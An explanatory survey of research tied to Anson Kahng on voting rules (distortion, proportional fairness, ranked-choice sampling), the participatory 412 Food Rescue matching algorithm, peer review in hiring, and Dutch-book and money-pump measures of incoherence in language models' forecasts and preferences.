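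In the two-voter election, choosing a gives a ratio of about 2.9 with these utilities, and the worst case is 3. A coin toss gives an expected total of 1 whatever the utilities are, and the best option can give at most 1.5, so the coin toss has a distortion of 1.5. Randomising also helps in larger elections, where the lowest possible distortion grows in proportion to m² for rules that always pick a definite winner, but only to √m for lotteries.

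Before 2022, researchers knew that no lottery could have a worst-case distortion below √m/2, but the distortion of the best known rule grew slightly faster than √m. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), Ebadian, Kahng, Dominik Peters and Nisarg Shah presented a rule whose distortion is at most 2√m, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

### The Stable Lottery Rule

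The rule uses committees made up of √m of the m options. Ideally, a committee would be representative, meaning that for any option a outside it, fewer than one in √m voters prefer a to every member. Such a committee does not always exist, but a lottery over committees can always meet the condition on average. With probability 1/2, the rule draws a committee from this lottery and picks one of its members at random. Otherwise, it picks one of all m options at random.

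Most voters like some committee member at least as much as the best option, a, so the committee's members together give them at least as much utility as a does. The remaining voters number fewer than n/√m on average, and each gets at most 1 less utility from the committee than from a. The committee's combined utility is therefore at least that of a minus n/√m. Picking one of its √m members at random gives at least the utility of a divided by √m, minus n/m. Picking at random from all options gives each voter 1/m, or n/m in total, which offsets the n/m loss. The rule uses each method half the time, so it guarantees at least the utility of a divided by 2√m.

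With 100 options, the rule guarantees at least 1/20 of the best possible utility, and no rule can guarantee more than 1/5. The bound is of little use in elections with few options. With four options, the rule's distortion bound is 4, the same as for drawing an option at random.

Earlier work implies that the rule must also sometimes reward dishonest ballots, because the distortion of any rule that never does so grows at least as fast as √(m log m). The harmonic rule, a lottery based partly on giving 1/k points to the option in position k on each ballot, achieves this rate and gives voters no reason to lie.

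In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) credit the 2022 rule with settling the growth rate, then study specific elections. Their algorithm finds the best lottery for a given set of ballots faster than earlier methods. They also calculated the exact worst-case distortion of common randomised scoring rules for up to five options. The values were much lower than the general bounds suggested and led to different recommendations about which rule to use. For most political elections, these values are more informative than the √m result.

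### Proportional fairness

A high total utility can hide the neglect of a minority, so Ebadian and colleagues also studied proportional fairness. For a lottery x over the options, the measure is

PF(x) = max over options a of (1/n) Σ u_i(a)/u_i(x)

where u_i(a) is voter i's utility for a, and u_i(x) is that voter's expected utility from the lottery. It is the largest average factor by which voters' utilities could grow if a replaced the lottery. The best possible value is 1. If any voter expects nothing from the lottery but values some option, PF is infinite, so a lottery with a low value cannot ignore anyone. In the two-voter election, choosing a outright leaves the second voter with nothing and makes PF infinite, while a coin toss keeps it at or below 1.5 for all utilities consistent with the ballots.

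If the utilities are known, some lottery always achieves a PF of 1. Kahng and his co-authors proved that a rule using only rankings can guarantee a PF of at most 2(1 + ln 2m) for m options, or about 12.6 for 100 options, and that the best guarantee of any such rule must grow at least in proportion to log m. The result also applies to dividing a budget among projects, where each project's probability in the lottery becomes its share of the money. A low PF then limits how much any group could gain by spending its proportional share separately.

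Efficiency and fairness need not conflict. In an election with the ballots *a* > *b* > *c*, *b* > *a* > *c* and *a* > *c* > *b*, the lottery with the lowest distortion picks *a* with probability 0.588 and *b* otherwise, while the fairest lottery picks *a* with probability 0.586.

### Stronger ballots, district budgets and polls

*Voting with Preference Intensities* (2023), by Kahng, Mohamad Latifian and Shah, studies ballots that collect some of the missing information by letting voters mark especially strong preferences (listed on ML Anthology's *Kahng, Anson* page). In the two-voter election, if only the second voter marked a strong preference, the ballots would show that b is the better choice.

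The 2021 paper on district-fair participatory budgeting, part of Kahng's thesis, instead assumes that utilities are known and studies how to distribute them between districts. Suppose two districts each have half of a city budget, enough to fund a local project worth 4 to their own residents. A bridge that uses the whole budget is worth 15 to the first district and 1 to the second. Building it would maximise total utility but leave the second district worse off than a separate election would. If the second district has another local project worth 4, the city can hold a lottery that builds the bridge with probability 4/7 and both of the second district's projects otherwise. The expected utilities are then about 8.6 for the first district and 4 for the second, so each expects at least the 4 it could get alone. However, the second district gets only 1 if the lottery selects the bridge.

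In *Sampling Winners in Ranked Choice Voting* (2024), Iceland, Kahng and Saber asked how well a sample of ballots predicts the winner under ranked choice voting. This rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those ballots to their next choices. A candidate's first-place votes can at most double in each round, so in an election with m candidates, the eventual winner may start with as little as 1/2^(m−1) of the first-place votes. With five candidates, a single random ballot may have only a 1 in 16 chance of ranking the winner first.

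Larger samples can be even worse at predicting the winner. The team constructed an election with eight ballots and four candidates in which removing any one ballot changes the winner, so a sample of seven is always wrong. Multiplying the ballots produces elections of any size with the same property. These examples depend on ties at almost every stage. In 275 real elections with between 143 and 39,401 votes, ranked choice voting on a sample was on average among the best of the methods tested for predicting the full result, even with 5% of the ballots, and its accuracy rose with sample size.

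These tests drew random samples from ballots that voters had cast. Pre-election polls have other sources of error too, because some people do not respond and others later change their minds. A post in the blog series *Survey Statistics* makes a similar point about 2026 work by Rosenman and Liang on uncertainty in ranked choice polls, noting that it focuses on sampling error, which is one of many sources of error.

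## Studies with people and with language models

### The problem at 412 Food Rescue

The food charity in Kahng's work on virtual democracy is 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh. Shops and other donors call when they have food that will soon expire. A staff dispatcher picks an organisation to receive it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with the charity on an algorithm that recommends recipients. Kahng is one of the paper's eleven authors.

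The charity wanted an algorithm because each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations on a busy day, and because 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the food. This imbalance was unintended, and arose because dispatchers in a hurry tended to choose organisations they remembered using recently.

Correcting it involves a trade-off. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers' time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipients may be too. Sending it to poorer areas may mean longer drives, and the charity has more trouble finding volunteers for those. The team asked the people involved how many extra miles a needier recipient is worth, because no calculation can determine that.

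### Two models of each participant

The study began with 23 participants: the three employees who oversaw the matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one) and six donors. The team used earlier interviews to choose eight factors that a decision could depend on: travel time, the recipient's size, the income, poverty rate and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood, the time since its last donation, the number of recent donations, and the type of food. The team left out addresses and types of organisation because they might have hinted at clients' race, gender or age and biased the answers.

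In the first session, each participant compared 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients while thinking aloud. The team fit a preference model to the answers that gives each factor a weight, as Noothigattu and colleagues had done with the Moral Machine data. Neural networks and decision trees were no more accurate and were harder to explain.

In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, assigning points to different levels of each factor. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models. In the third session, they saw both models as unlabelled graphs, reviewed the cases where the two disagreed, and chose the one that better represented their views. Of the 15 people who completed every session, ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

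The team also tested both models on 50 new comparisons. For the 14 participants with complete results, the learned models predicted 83% of answers on average, compared with 78% for the handwritten rules. The test somewhat favours the learned models, because many participants had retrained them last, after thinking the problem through. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% for one volunteer to 94% for a food pantry employee. The theoretical paper on virtual democracy uses a single noise parameter φ for all voters, which does not capture this variation. With κ = 5, the average of 83% corresponds to a φ of about 0.6 instead of 0.5.

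More data would reduce some of these errors, but people's preferences would still depend on how the team asked about them. One employee's scoring rule favoured recipients in poor areas, but her answers to the comparisons favoured short trips because the comparisons reminded her of her daily work. She chose the learned model over her rule because she found it more realistic. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, even though it predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case judgments. The theory assumes that each voter has one true ranking, which the model predicts with some error. These two participants each had two rankings, and accuracy on further comparisons could not show which was the true one.

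### Dividing the votes

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one participant thought some groups should have more influence than others. The team averaged the weights the participants proposed and divided each group's share equally among its members.

| Group | Models | Group's share of the vote | Share per model |
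|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

Participants gave the staff the most weight because they run the operation and know it best. Donors gave their own group the least, since their involvement ends when the food leaves the building. As a result, one employee has as much influence as five recipient organisations. This matters because the staff's models put most weight on travel time and the time since the last donation, while the other groups gave roughly equal weight to everything except the recipient's size.

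The final algorithm used all 23 models, including those of the eight people who left the study early because their schedules or jobs changed. These eight never chose between a learned model and a rule, but their models have about a fifth of the vote. Four of the eight were donors, so two-thirds of the donors' votes come from models that their owners never reviewed.

The algorithm shows the dispatcher the top twelve recipients, with each one's Borda score, its average rank in each group, and any factor on which it is in the top 10%. The dispatcher makes the final decision, and almost all participants wanted a person to stay in charge. One employee said a computer would never know which recipient loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

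### What participants thought of it

All participants said the charity's openness to different groups made them trust it and the algorithm more, and made the algorithm seem fairer. Eight came to think better of the charity, in some cases because they had found the decisions hard themselves. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, but she began to doubt this when she saw their models.

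Openness could also reduce trust. One volunteer was disappointed that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food. She still thought the algorithm was fair, because everyone had helped build it, but she trusted the charity less.

These opinions come from interviews by the team that built the system, with no comparison group. One donor said he found the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, and that trust would be hard to reproduce on a larger scale. The participants' approval of the Borda count is also weak evidence for that rule. Some liked that it gave every organisation a score, and some called it democratic, but three said they could not think of an alternative.

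### A test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations the charity had received over five months in 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. One of their measures was the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
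| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share going to the less-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poorer areas and slightly shortened the typical trip. Choosing recipients at random also spreads donations evenly (it gave a Gini index of 32), but unlike the algorithm, it does not favour poorer areas.

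The comparison probably makes the algorithm look better than it is. The simulation excluded recipients that could not take the type of food or were not open long enough that day, but real recipients can also refuse a donation, and volunteers can decline a trip. The dispatchers' record reflects such difficulties. In practice, a dispatcher would also choose from the twelve recommendations and might go back to familiar recipients.

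The test also does not show that participation caused the improvement. Lee and colleagues did not compare their algorithm with one that a programmer wrote without consulting anyone. A simple rule that favoured nearby organisations in poor areas with few recent donations might have done as well. The case for involving stakeholders therefore rests mainly on the interviews and on the argument that the people affected should settle the trade-off.

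The team had already built the tool into the charity's software and planned to deploy it next so they could study its long-term effects.

### Who had no vote

The people who eat the food did not take part, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues explain that clients usually don't know how the food reaches them, so they could not weigh the effects on donors and volunteers. For privacy reasons, the charity also had no contact details for clients. The lack of contact details was a real obstacle, but the first reason is less convincing. Clients don't need to understand the deliveries to have a view on whether poverty should count for more than the size of an organisation, and donors had a vote although they don't see what happens after the food leaves.

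The participants were unrepresentative in other ways. They had answered an email from the charity, and all but one were white. Of the 16 who reported their education, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. Lee and colleagues say this reflects the makeup of Pittsburgh's volunteers and non-profit staff, and that they kept the group small to get detailed feedback. They planned to recruit clients and more people from minorities for the next version.

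They also expected little strategic voting, since each model affects many unpredictable decisions and participants can hardly foresee which answers would benefit them. This is plausible for a single donation, but over many donations a food pantry in a very poor area would gain from exaggerating the importance of poverty, whatever the details of each case. With 3% of the vote, it would not gain much, but several similar organisations might.

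The groups in the study broadly agreed, which made it an easy case for voting in one respect. All of them ranked distance among their three most important factors and favoured recipients in greater need. Lee and colleagues left open whether voting would be enough in a polarised community or whether people would need to talk to each other first. Participants did some of this deliberation on their own. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, noticed the inconsistency while writing a rule, and decided that size should not matter.

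### Job applicants who rank each other

*HirePeer* (2020), by Yasmine Kotturi, Kahng, Procaccia and Chinmay Kulkarni, is about job applicants, who have a much stronger motive to be dishonest. Employers on online marketplaces for skilled freelancers struggle to judge large numbers of applicants, and reputation scores inflate over time. In HirePeer, applicants assess each other's application materials, and an impartial rule like those in Kahng's thesis combines the assessments. In three studies, impartiality encouraged honesty only if the team explained it to workers in terms of its effects. The assessments were accurate, though the impartial rule reduced accuracy slightly, and workers valued the feedback on their applications.

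### Dutch books and money pumps

In *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2026), Kahng, his doctoral student Alina Chadwick and the Rochester philosopher Jens Kipper studied inconsistent answers from language models. The paper appears in the proceedings of a conference on human and artificial rationality held in Paris in September 2025. Dutch books and money pumps are decision theory terms for ways to take money from someone whose judgments are inconsistent.

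A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 50% chance of no rain. By those estimates, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents is a fair price for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying both tickets costs $1.10 and returns $1 whether or not it rains.

A money pump exploits circular preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement, can start with A, pay to swap it for C, pay again to swap C for B, and pay a third time to get A back, losing $3 in total. Gustafsson (2022) shows that the argument works even if only the last swap costs anything. The majority cycles in Condorcet's paradox have the same circular form.

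In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) summarises the paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper as finding that language models give incoherent probabilities and circular preferences, which an opponent can exploit directly with Dutch books and money pumps. The remedy is post-processing, or correcting a model's answers after it produces them. Andrews does not say which models the researchers tested or how well the corrections worked.

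In the rain example, a simple correction would lower both probabilities by five points, to 55% and 45%. For circular preferences, one could choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the model's answers. The preference models in WeBuildAI automatically remove a participant's circular choices from the predicted ranking, because they give each option a score and scores always produce a consistent order. However, the participants could examine the result and reject it.

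### Measuring incoherence

Andrews instead proposes using training to reduce inconsistency. The proposal relies on theorems that behaviour passes a certain test if and only if some coherent set of beliefs or goals could explain it. For probabilities, Andrews uses Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of forecasts is open to a Dutch book exactly when no probability distribution fits it. For preferences, he uses Sydney Afriat's theorem about how a buyer divides a budget at different prices. A third theorem covers beliefs and preferences together. The tests need only the model's own answers, so developers could generate many questions and penalise inconsistency without knowing the right answers.

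Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, applied the first of these tests to 15 models. They showed each model 60 days of returns for a stock and asked 14 questions about the probability that the next day's return would fall within various ranges. The ranges overlapped, so coherent answers had to satisfy known constraints. In one especially incoherent case, a model put the chance of a small fall at 40% and of a small rise at 38.33%, which add up to 78.33%, but put the chance of one or the other at 81.67%. An opponent who bet on both and against the combination, with a third of a dollar on each, would make about 1.1 cents whatever happened.

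They measure incoherence as the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar of total stakes. They prove that this equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any one probability. The rain forecasts would score 0.05, which matches the five-point correction.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model from August 2025, had the lowest average score, 0.002. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.199, and its forecasts needed corrections of about 20 percentage points. Newer and generally more capable models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B on this task. The models differed much less in accuracy, although the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

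Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions to GPT-OSS-120B. Incoherence rose when they asked about two stocks or several days together, which adds constraints. It also rose when they included irrelevant remarks, such as that the person asking had drunk coffee that morning. The worst remarks, including one that expressed optimism, increased it about tenfold. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical each time. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt almost eliminated the incoherence.

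The model could give coherent answers when given the related questions together, so its incoherence came partly from answering them separately. Post-processing can likewise correct a forecast only if the program has a record of which other forecasts must agree with it, and a user who asks one question may never supply the related ones. Training could in principle improve single answers as well, and *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a method for training models against Dutch books.

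*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) checks whether a model gives the same event the same probability under different descriptions, whether it ever rates a broader event as less likely than a narrower one within it, and whether its probabilities add up correctly. It treats a Dutch book as either present or absent, because an opponent can multiply any guaranteed profit by raising the stakes. Andrews and Sarkar instead limit the total stake, which lets them distinguish a rounding error from a 20-point contradiction.

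There is less evidence on money pumps. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's older Llama 2 and 3 models and found that their preferences were mostly free of cycles. The exceptions were all versions trained for chat or to follow instructions. Andrews also cites a 2026 study in which language models often violated the standard axioms of rational choice, but less often when they used more reasoning.

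Andrews sees a drawback in training a model with a measure of inconsistency based on how much money an opponent could pump out of it. A tiny change in the model's choices can make that amount jump, so he prefers measures that change gradually. He also stresses that removing inconsistency does not make a model's goals good or its beliefs true. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent, because no Dutch book can be made against those forecasts.
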